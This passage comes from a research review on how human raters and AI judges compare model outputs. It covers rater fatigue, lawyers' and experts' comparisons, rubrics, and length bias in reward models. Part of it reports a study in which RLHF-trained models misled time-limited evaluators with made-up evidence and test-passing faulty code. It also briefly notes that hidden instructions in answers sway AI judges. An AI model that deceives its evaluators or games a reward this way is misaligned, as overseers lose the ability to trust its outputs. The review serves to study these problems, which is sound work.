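Asking raters to explain their choices might reveal whether they have read the candidates, but explaining can take far longer than judging. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared chatbot replies, then watched a replay of their on-screen actions and explained their choices aloud.

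Choosing the more helpful reply took 57 seconds on average, and explaining the choice took 275. For harmlessness, the times were 56 and 309 seconds. In an hour, a rater could therefore make about 63 helpfulness judgments without explanations or 11 with them. The true ratio may be a little less extreme, because the researchers removed pauses of more than 30 seconds from the judging times, which could have excluded time raters spent reading without touching the mouse.

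The explanations contained useful information. He and colleagues gave AI judges examples of one person's past choices and asked them to predict which of three options that person would choose next. On helpfulness, the judges were right 50.1% of the time with the choices alone and 53.7% with explanations added. Adding raw logs of clicks and scrolling instead of explanations lowered accuracy to 49.2%.

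Chang and colleagues had more success with reading data, raising the accuracy of predicted preferences from 55% to 64%. This may be because they first condensed the data into measures such as reading time and how far the person got into each answer, since a long list of mouse movements is hard to interpret, even for a language model.

These explanations came after the choice, so they could not make it more careful. Raters can also give reasons while they judge, which may take much less time. In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, highlights and written reasons added only 9% to the time.

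### When raters shift in the same direction

If tired raters judge differently and lean the same way, their mistakes will not average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through this case for distress, hypothesizing that raters under lasting strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation and postpone practical advice. They have no direct evidence that this has happened in RLHF, but their arithmetic applies equally to tired raters who stop reading before the rent table and lean toward Report B.

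Let p₀ be the probability that a rater in a normal state picks B. If a share f of the judgments comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the probability by δ, the overall probability is

p = p₀ + fδ.

With p₀ = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the result is 53%, no matter how many judgments the developer collects and even if every rater works alone.

Shared working conditions make the shift harder to detect. If N raters work in groups of n, and judgments within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only about

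N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 48. The margin of error on a single comparison would grow from about 3 percentage points to 14, easily enough to hide a 3-point shift. The correlation is an illustrative value, since nobody has measured it among RLHF raters.

Training can then magnify the shift. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to B's reward relative to A's. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of producing B over A by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

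Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive five predictions from their hypothesis. One is about raters: the longer they have been exposed to distressing content, the more they should prefer unconditionally validating answers. The rest are about the finished models:

- The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters should differ most on emotional prompts.
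- Affected models should offer more validation, relative to redirection, when a user is in distress.
- On prompts at the border between a safety refusal and emotional support, they should lean toward support.

Outsiders can test the predictions about models, but a positive result would not show that strained raters caused the comforting style, because a company might have chosen it deliberately. Testing the prediction about raters is more direct but requires companies' own records of individual raters.

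## Lawyers and other professionals comparing finished work

Two studies asked experienced professionals to compare the kind of documents they produce at work. In one, lawyers typically took about two minutes to choose between two AI-written legal documents. In the other, experts from 44 occupations took over an hour per comparison.

### Two minutes per choice

The 51 practicing lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms and took part pro bono. Snorkel AI, a company that sells expert judgments to AI developers, recruited the other 40 and supported the research. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and included writing to a client about what it may do before a deal closes and listing the contradictions in a set of trial documents.

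For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels: intermediate, good and excellent. Each prompt asked for the same level in six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The researchers deliberately kept the differences between levels modest. Asked to choose between neighboring levels, another model, GPT-5.4, picked excellent over good 69% of the time and good over intermediate 67% of the time.

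Lawyers saw three documents per task, one from each level. On alternate tasks, they compared all three pairs and could not declare a tie. On the rest, they scored each document against a rubric that Harvey's experts had written. In comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level document 66.9% of the time. With rubrics, the higher-level document got the higher score in only 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, while the median rubric score took 4.73 minutes.

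The medians may overstate the time saved by comparing. As with the book summaries, each document appeared in two of the three pairs, so the first comparison probably took the longest, and the median mostly reflects the other two. Rubric scoring doesn't have this pattern because each score involves a new document. The average across both methods was about 4.8 minutes, longer than either median, so some judgments took far longer than the typical one.

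### What happens when 17 lawyers vote

The study's most striking result is a second measure, for which the researchers pooled all the judgments on a task into one ranking of the three levels. They used the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons and average scores for rubrics. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this ranking and the intended one. For three items without ties, the formula is

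ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 4,

where each d is the number of places by which a level is out of position. The intended order scores 1, swapping two neighbors gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1. Random rankings average 0. Over the 30 tasks, comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubrics 0.150.

Pooling the lawyers' judgments widens the gap between comparisons (66.9% correct individually) and rubrics (54.2%) because individual mistakes cancel out. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of the 17 will be right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority will be right only 64% of the time. The actual pooled rankings were similar. Comparisons put neighboring levels in the right order 88% of the time and the top and bottom levels 97% of the time, while rubrics were right 57% of the time in both cases.

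Yang pointed out in a talk about the study that, with enough independent raters, even 51% accuracy would produce a correlation of 1. Pooling also makes grades more reliable. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96.

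A high correlation therefore describes the lawyers' combined judgments, but a developer who buys one judgment per pair gets one lawyer's 66.9%. The correlation also doesn't show why the lawyers were right as a group. The higher-level documents were usually longer, so lawyers who always picked the longer document without reading either would have scored well too.

Individual lawyers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. When two of them judged the same levels on the same task, they favored the same level 55.3% of the time. Two people who each pick the higher level with probability 0.669, independently, would agree

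0.669² + 0.331² ≈ 55.7%

of the time. So apart from a general leaning toward the higher level, the lawyers showed no sign of a shared view about particular tasks. They usually saw different versions of the documents, however, which would hide some real agreement.

### How much of the preference went with length

At 238 words a minute, a reader can get through about 460 words in 1.92 minutes. Yang and colleagues don't report average word counts, but in half of their pairs, one document was at least about 595 words longer than the other. Those extra words alone would take 2.5 minutes to read.

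Suppose one such pair had documents of 1,000 and 1,595 words. Reading both in 1.92 minutes would require about 1,350 words a minute. A lawyer who read each document only once, and remembered it perfectly for the next comparison, would still need to average about 680 words a minute. The typical comparison almost certainly involved skimming, as the mouse-tracking studies would suggest. It also left little time to check anything against the source files, some of which were over 100 pages long. Under the instructions, lawyers could search or skim these files and should spend no more than 20 minutes on any one judgment.

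Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may have been quick partly because lawyers used shortcuts such as favoring the longer document. Their estimate that about 66% of the above-chance preference went with length, based on the 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed, comes from a simple model. Let q be the advantage that the better document gets from everything except length, and l the advantage that a document gets from being longer. Then the better document should win with these probabilities:

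- when it is longer: 0.5 + q + l
- when it is shorter: 0.5 + q − l

Half the difference between the two win rates is l, and the share associated with length is l / (q + l). The overall win rate of 66.9% is 16.9 points above chance. If the 66% share applies here, about 11 of those points are associated with length and 6 with everything else. Reversing the lengths would lower the win rate to about 45%, so lawyers would slightly prefer the weaker document.

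If the regenerated documents gained substance as well as length, the estimate would be too high because it would attribute the effect of that substance to length. If the lawyers noticed padding and disliked it, the estimate is too low. Yang and colleagues also caution that length may itself be part of the quality of legal work.

In another analysis, the researchers tried to predict the lawyers' choices from surface features alone, including word count, sentence length, reading difficulty and the number of headings. On tasks held out from fitting, the predictions scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This result fits either explanation, since thorough documents also tend to have more headings.

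The most experienced lawyers chose the higher-level document least often. Those with up to seven years of practice chose it about 74% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the seven lawyers with at least 20 years. That group is too small to show whether they were less impressed by length, skimmed more, or cared about something other than the six qualities in the prompt.

### Over an hour per choice

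*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks drawn from the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average, and the finished products included spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering drawings as well as written documents. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled products, including one by a human professional and at least one by a model. They ranked the products and explained their ranking.

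Grading took over an hour per comparison on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, those comparisons take about 2,000 hours, roughly eight times as long as all the judgments in the lawyers' study.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues coded each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is then

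1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so a tie against a win counts as half. The average was 70.8%, compared with 50% for chance, or 56% if the experts chose at random among a win, a loss and a tie. Chance agreement is higher still for a model that usually loses, at 82% if it loses nine times in ten and nobody declares a tie. This may help explain why experts agreed most about the weakest models, although bad work is also simply easier to recognize.

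An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Measured from the 50% expected by chance, the grader's agreement was about three quarters of the experts'.

The researchers also asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred the model's work to the human's. The most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but not as good. Experts rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% as catastrophic. A win–loss record would count a slightly dull memo and a dangerous one equally, as one loss each.

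Experts could sometimes guess which model had produced a piece of work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself. The more an expert reads, the more chances they have to notice such clues.

### Formatting in professional work

The experts cared about appearance even when they had an hour to spend. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' written explanations by the main reason each model lost. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, and experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out for layout and visual design, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy.

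Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its slide decks had egregious formatting errors. The researchers then prompted the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of slide decks with these errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The researchers also told the model to check for correctness and be less wordy, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain.

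A preference for clean formatting can be justified, because a client would reasonably reject slides with the text cut off. It becomes a bias when it outweighs a more important problem, such as the wrong rent in Report B. The experiment did not separate these cases, because the experts did not see the same content with both good and bad formatting.

### Doing, reviewing and redoing a task

Patwardhan and colleagues used the grading times to ask whether a professional would save time by trying a model first. The professional reviews the model's work, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the task by hand. The expected time is

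T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time to review its work, H is the time a person needs to do the task, and w is the probability that the model's work is good enough. For w, the researchers used the model's win rate against the human professional. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109.

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a win rate of 39%. The expected time when trying it first is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so this approach is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. GPT-4o, an older model, won only 12.5% of the time, so trying it first would have raised the total to about 464 minutes. The break-even win rate is w = (M + R) / H, or about 28% for these tasks. Below that rate, reviewing takes more time than it saves.

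If the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time becomes (M + R) / w. That is 291 minutes for GPT-5 but nearly 15 hours for GPT-4o, because the professional would have to review eight GPT-4o attempts on average.

The analysis does not measure how long it takes to fix a model's work. It assumes that fixing takes as long as doing the task from scratch. This is probably too pessimistic for work that experts found acceptable but subpar, since correcting one rent figure is much quicker than writing a new warehouse report. On the other hand, the formula assumes that reviewers can recognize good work, although experts often disagreed about which work was better. It also does not account for catastrophic errors that reviewers miss.

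The 109 minutes is a rough estimate of review time. Grading software recorded how long experts took the first time they graded a task, when they had to read the request and reference files and compare at least two products. A professional checking a single attempt at a familiar task would have less to read. The 404 minutes came from experts' own reports of how long the task had taken them, and other experts checked those reports.

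### Did more time bring more agreement?

Raters agreed more in the hour-long comparisons than in the two-minute ones, but the pattern disappears when we add the two earlier studies of AI-written answers and research reports.

| Study | Time per comparison | Agreement between two raters | How it treats ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1.9 minutes (median) | 55% | Not allowed |
| Nakano and colleagues | About 10 minutes | 73% | Half credit |
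| Hwang and colleagues | About 16 minutes | 55% | No credit against a win |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Over an hour | 71% | Half credit |

The two studies with agreement above 70% gave half credit, unlike the two near 55%. The lawyers usually judged different versions of the documents, while the GDPval experts judged the same ones. Yang and colleagues also chose quality levels that were hard to tell apart, whereas some of the models in GDPval were much worse than the professionals they were compared with. Any of these differences could explain the gap in agreement, even if the extra time had no effect.

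The time needed to compare outputs also depends on the material. A GDPval expert might need an hour just to open the files and understand a seven-hour task, so might have had no more time per page than the lawyers.

In the lawyers' study, slower comparisons were somewhat more accurate. The lawyers chose the higher-level document 70.8% of the time in evaluations that took longer than the median, and 64.9% of the time in faster ones. With rubrics, the two rates were nearly equal, at 54.4% and 53.7%. This is the two studies' most direct evidence about time, but the researchers did not assign the lawyers to work quickly or slowly. More careful lawyers may take longer, and some tasks may take longer and also have clearer differences between the documents.

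A better test would give randomly chosen lawyers two, ten or sixty minutes for the same pairs and count how many in each group found a planted error.

### Rubrics as an alternative

A rubric can direct a rater to the part of a document that matters. One for the warehouse reports might include "gives the correct yearly rent for every site". To answer yes or no, the rater must look at the rent table. The scores also show why one report did better. Nagl argues that rubrics should therefore be the default where people need reasons for a grade, as in law exams.

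There is good evidence that rubrics reduce disagreement. Nagl describes a German mock law exam, marked on an 18-point scale, in which graders' marks for the same script were spread over 5.25 points without a scoring scheme and 2.94 points with one. Specific criteria also help AI judges. In *RubricsTree* (2026), replacing general principles with detailed yes-or-no criteria raised an automated grader's agreement with six health experts from 0.291 to 0.876, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

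Rubrics did so badly in the lawyers' study partly because most criteria did not distinguish between the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on a single criterion, both got the same points about three quarters of the time. Excellent documents got more points than intermediate ones 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. Many criteria asked for specific content. One rubric, for example, gave points for mentioning particular phrases from a witness's testimony. If all three documents mentioned them, they correctly got the same points, even if one had deeper analysis.

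The lawyers may also have skimmed while scoring. The rubrics had 13 criteria on average, so a median of 4.73 minutes leaves about 22 seconds per criterion, including the time to read the document.

Deductions caused another problem when GPT-5.4 did the scoring. It gave better documents more points for good content but also deducted more for faults, on average 3.0 points from excellent documents and 1.9 from intermediate ones. This may be because the rubrics deducted points for every instance of a fault, and longer documents can contain more instances. Without deductions, excellent documents had higher pooled scores than intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the human scorers' results.

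Nagl objects that the study favored comparisons. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real legal answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference that rubrics are good at detecting. Yang and colleagues partly address the objection with documents that mixed strong and weak qualities. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons, at 58% versus 45%. The researchers did not repeat this test with lawyers, and even the mixed documents varied in general qualities rather than in which legal issues they covered.

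Comparisons may help most when criteria are vague. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts judge paintings, and pairwise judgments were more consistent than ratings on all five qualities studied. The gain was largest for overall quality and for *yijing*, roughly the mood or artistic conception of a painting, and smallest for the use of color. By analogy, it may be better to compare warehouse reports when judging how persuasive they are, and to use a rubric when checking whether their rents are right.

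Rubrics take experts a long time to write. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work for AI models, has 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric items. Nagl reports that each question, including its rubric, took about three expert hours, which comes to roughly 2,550 hours in total. At their median speed, the lawyers could have made about 94 comparisons in the three hours spent on one question.

If people also do the scoring, a rubric may never recover this time, since in the lawyers' study each score took longer than a comparison. A rubric saves time when an AI judge can apply it to thousands of outputs. The PLawBench researchers chose an AI judge because they considered manual scoring too complex. They tested candidate models on at least 10% of the questions in each area, had three legal experts grade every response, and picked the model that agreed most with the experts.

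A rubric can also miss the error that matters most. Nagl describes a Polish test in which a model wrote three judgments for an exam that qualifies people to hear procurement appeals. The exam committee gave them 8 to 37 points out of 100 and failed all three for fundamental errors. An AI judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. The warehouse rubric could fail in the same way if the rent is one criterion among 13, because Report B would lose only one point for getting it wrong and might regain that point by covering an extra site. Nagl recommends deciding in advance which errors should fail an answer outright, though the Polish researchers did not test whether such a rule would have caught the errors in these judgments.

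The opposite mistake is to penalize a good answer that the rubric's author did not foresee, such as a report that recommends renting space in someone else's warehouse. Rubric-based AI judges can also be manipulated. Nagl cites research in which instructions hidden in an answer changed the grade in 56.9% of attacks on average.

Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods by giving raters a rubric to consult while they compare. In a study of American law-school exams that Nagl reviews, an AI judge that used the professor's rubric to compare answers did no better than one that scored them separately. Human raters might benefit more, because with a rubric they could be prompted to check the rent table before they choose and could still decide for themselves how much the extra site is worth.

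## Preference for longer answers, and what training does with it

The lawyers who compared AI-written documents tended to choose the longer one, but its extra words may have included useful legal work. A test that lengthens an answer only with empty padding avoids this problem.

### Padded peer reviews

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran such a test at NeurIPS, where researchers review each other's papers. They lengthened one review of each of 10 papers from the 2022 conference by hand, repeating the summary in other boxes of the form, copying in the paper's abstract, writing out the multiple-choice answers, and restating each box's heading at its start. The average review grew from 268 words to 755.

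The 458 participants had all reviewed for the conference, but none had reviewed the papers in the experiment. Each received one of the papers with either its original review or a padded version of that review, chosen at random, and scored the review's quality on a seven-point scale. The original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29.

Goldberg and colleagues also paired every score for a padded review with every score for its original. The padded version scored higher in 64% of these pairs, counting ties as half, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 69%. If padding made no difference, the figure would be 50%. On average, padded reviews scored 0.58 points higher among ordinary reviewers and 0.39 points higher among the 124 senior reviewers who oversee them.

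Participants also rated four specific qualities on five-point scales. Padding raised ratings of coverage, meaning whether the review dealt with everything it should, by 0.83 points, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for the other three. Skimming could explain this, since a form with plenty of text in every box looks complete to someone who doesn't notice the repetition. But the researchers didn't track what people read.

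Each participant saw only one version, so the trial doesn't show what would happen in a direct comparison. Someone who saw both versions side by side would probably notice that the longer one added nothing, and might mark it down. Padding is harder to notice when comparing two different reports, because a reader can't identify the padding in one by checking it against the other. The participants were also volunteers who knew their scores had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than they would for a real decision.

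The study also found a larger bias than the one toward length. In a separate analysis without random assignment, authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than reviews that recommended rejecting it, even when the two were similar in length and others had rated them similarly.

### How often people choose the longer answer

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) looked for a preference for length in three existing datasets by counting how often the longer answer was the preferred one. The longer answer won in 55.7% of the human comparisons from WebGPT and 59.6% of the preferences inferred from votes on a technical question site. In the third dataset, where a model had written pairs of replies, one meant to be better and one worse, the reply meant to be better was longer in 63.1% of pairs.

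The WebGPT raters leaned only slightly toward longer answers. They had a detailed procedure to follow and were paid by the hour, and the answers averaged only 169 tokens, so they had less reason to skim than someone comparing two long reports.

The evidence from a much larger dataset is mixed. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million preferences between answers to questions that need several sentences of explanation. Most come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. An answer counts as preferred if it was posted later than its rival but still ended up with a higher score. Voters didn't have to read both answers, so each preference is weaker evidence than a rater's comparison.

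The researchers had software score about 5,000 pairs of answers on nine qualities and fitted a simple model to predict which answer voters preferred. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights, at 0.59 and 0.41. Conciseness had a smaller positive weight of 0.17, and factuality had a weight of only 0.05. Voters may still have cared about errors, since the software may have measured factuality badly or both answers may usually have been accurate. The simple model predicted voters' choices correctly 68% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o (69%).

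When AI judges disagreed with human voters in the test set, the voters had often preferred the shorter answer. This was true of 248 of GPT-4o's 419 disagreements (59%), 248 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 432 (57%), and 232 of Llama 4 Scout's 431 (54%). These judges seem to favor longer answers more than the voters did, although the counts leave out pairs on which judges and voters agreed.

Public comparison sites, called arenas, collect preferences with even less supervision. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe an arena that the French government launched in October 2024. It had collected over 250,000 votes by February 2026, mostly on French conversations. Visitors need no account and are not paid.

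Termignon and colleagues warn that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully, or may go by length, tone or formatting. They have not measured how often this happens, and without user accounts it would be hard to follow one person's votes over time. They describe this as noise that makes individual votes less reliable. But if people who skim tend to pick the longer answer, their votes will also shift the ranking.

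### How training magnifies a slight preference

A reward model can learn to favor longer answers much more strongly than raters do. Singhal and colleagues trained one on each of their three datasets, then had it score sets of eight answers to the same question. Within these sets, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for the technical questions and 0.67 for the dialogue data. The WebGPT reward model learned to score mainly by length, although always picking the longer answer would have matched raters only 55.7% of the time.

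To find out why, the researchers looked at how confidently the reward models ranked the pairs in their own training data. The models ranked most pairs with almost no confidence, which suggests they had learned little from them. When they were confident, they usually favored the longer answer, including in many pairs where the recorded preference was for the shorter one. Length is probably much easier for a model to learn than whether a claim is true. If raters' judgments of substance are noisy, a weak but consistent preference for length may be the clearest pattern in the data.

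Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer to WebGPT's questions from 100 tokens to 230. To estimate how much of the gain in reward came from the added length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token bands and measured the gain within each band. The gain within bands was only 2% of the total for WebGPT, compared with 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical questions. The technical answers were already close to the maximum length, so the model had less room to raise its reward by adding words.

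The earlier calculation for tired raters shows how a slight preference can have such a large effect. If the longer of two answers wins 55.7% of the time, the fitted reward gap is

ln(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 0.23.

With the penalty of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the odds of the longer answer would in theory rise by a factor of exp(0.23 / 0.04), or about 300, but real training stops well short of this.

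The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length, which was longer than the model's usual answers. In the WebGPT setting, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the reward model. In the other two settings, the length formula did slightly better than the reward model.

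The extra words did not account for all of the improvement. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula won 56% with answers of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged the model from repeating itself, so it had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

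An obvious remedy is to balance the training data, removing pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. The results varied a lot:

- For the technical questions, the trained model wrote much shorter answers (148 tokens instead of 257), and AI judges preferred them to those from ordinary training 57% of the time.
- For the dialogues, the correlation between length and reward hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.
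- For WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model then agreed with raters only 52.6% of the time, little better than guessing.

Once length no longer predicted the choice, the reward model could learn almost nothing else from the nearly 20,000 WebGPT comparisons. Comparisons of long reports could have the same problem. A larger model might have learned more, since the language model in these experiments had only 7 billion parameters.

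Reward models released after this study also gave longer answers higher scores. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 write concise, ordinary and detailed answers and scored them with ten widely used reward models. All ten gave the concise answers the lowest average score and the detailed answers the highest, though the detailed answers may have scored higher partly because they were better.

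### Raters with three minutes to decide

Training can also produce errors that are harder for raters to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how people judged model outputs before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning. Unlike most of the raters described so far, these people looked at one output at a time and decided whether it was correct.

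In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 3,750 words and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the whole passage at 240 words a minute would take about 16 minutes, so they had to skim. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program. They could run it and write their own tests.

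The researchers trained two reading models, one with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on general chatbot votes. The programming model earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This rule imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

| Task | Rise in approval | Share of wrong judgments, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
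|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs from the trained models, although training barely improved the models' accuracy. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. Reduced effort was not the cause. In the reading task they used the full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

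After training, the reading models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that students found hard to follow. The students therefore relied on their own tests, which the model's faulty programs often passed.

A later reply by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how the models came to do this. They report major bugs that they say made the original training setup unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that optimizing for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

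The criticism concerns the training, so the measurements of the evaluators may still hold for the outputs they saw. Given three minutes and a long passage, evaluators accepted most of the wrong answers that came with a persuasive argument. But the criticism makes the study weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments.

### Judges that don't get tired

If fatigue were the only cause of length bias, AI judges should not have it, because they don't get tired and a developer can run each comparison in a fresh context.

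In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that a judge decided, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer than the loser. When the researchers made all the summaries of an article almost the same length, the longer one won only 57% of the time.

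This drop could have happened even if judges were not rewarding length. If one of the four models that wrote the summaries was both wordier and better, its summaries would at first win most comparisons and usually be the longer ones. With nearly equal lengths, they might win just as often, but the longer summary would win only about half the time, because which one was longer by about a word would be nearly random. A better test would check whether the models that used to write more won less often under the new limit.

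AI judges do not reward all extra text. Hu and colleagues pasted an answer three times in a row and found that GPT-4 preferred the original. It also marked down answers padded with loosely related detail. People gave the padded peer reviews higher scores, perhaps because the repetition was less obvious, or because nobody saw the original for comparison.

If AI judges do favor longer answers, a judge can have this bias without being tired. Fatigue could still cause the bias in people. Developers train many AI judges on human preferences, so the judges could have learned the bias from tired or hurried raters.

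AI judges also sometimes choose a summary by its position, a mistake that would look like carelessness in a person. Zarei and colleagues showed judges every pair of summaries in both orders and asked for a winner each time. Depending on the judge, between 24% and 53% of the pairs got contradictory verdicts because the judge picked the same position both times. A judge that chose at random would do this half the time. The favored position was usually the one next to the article, so moving the article could change which summary won. Allowing ties and having judges consider each criterion separately reduced the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%.

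These summaries were short, but the problem also occurs with long outputs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which compares AI judges' verdicts with experts' on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words. When the order of a pair changed, judges' verdicts were inconsistent in 10.6% to 78.7% of cases for creative texts and 21.1% to 55.6% for medical reviews. GPT-5.2 was the least consistent on medical reviews, and Kimi-K2.6 was among the more consistent judges on both.

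In one example, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of its molecules was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences dealt with the orientation. An AI judge gave it an overall score of 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. As with the padded peer reviews, length seems to have been mistaken for good coverage.

However, when Chen and colleagues sorted the outputs in each of six datasets by length, judges generally did worse on longer outputs in only three. The other three showed no consistent decline. Having something definite to check against mattered more than length. For long chains of reasoning with a right answer, giving judges the answer raised their average accuracy from 55% to 82%. Rubrics raised it from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports but only from 42% to 48% on another.

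In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) had AI judges mark the errors in translations. The judges marked fewer errors in longer texts and ranked translation systems less accurately, though ideally a judge would mark the same errors whether it saw a text in short pieces or all at once. Domhan and Zhu largely fixed this by prompting the judge to focus on particular sentences, or by training it further for the task.

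So a judge can miss errors in a long text without being tired, bored or in a hurry. Shorter shifts may therefore help human raters less than directing them to one part of a report at a time.

### Adjusting for length

Developers who cannot remove the preference for length when they collect judgments can try to correct for it afterward. AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, does this with a method from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. It then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predictions.

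Leaving out the instruction, a simplified version is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = q + bx,

where P is the probability that the new model wins, x is the number of extra words in its answer (in hundreds), b is the effect of each extra hundred words, and q is everything else about the model.

Suppose a new report-writing model wins 60% of comparisons when its report is 100 words longer than the baseline's, and 70% when it is 300 words longer. With equal numbers of each, its raw win rate is 65%. The adjustment then takes three steps:

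1. Convert the win rates to log odds. These are ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 and ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.
2. Find b. The log odds rise by 0.44 over 200 words, so b is about 0.22 per hundred words.
3. Set x to zero. This leaves q ≈ 0.41 − 0.22 ≈ 0.18 before rounding, which converts back to a win rate of about 55%.

The model still beats the baseline, but two thirds of its lead has gone.

Public arenas use a similar method called style control, which adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model to adjust each model's score for both. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied it to Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, and the ranking changed. The site, now called Arena, reports that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting had much smaller effects. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time. This may matter because a fast answer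 can seem more reliable, as Termignon and colleagues note.

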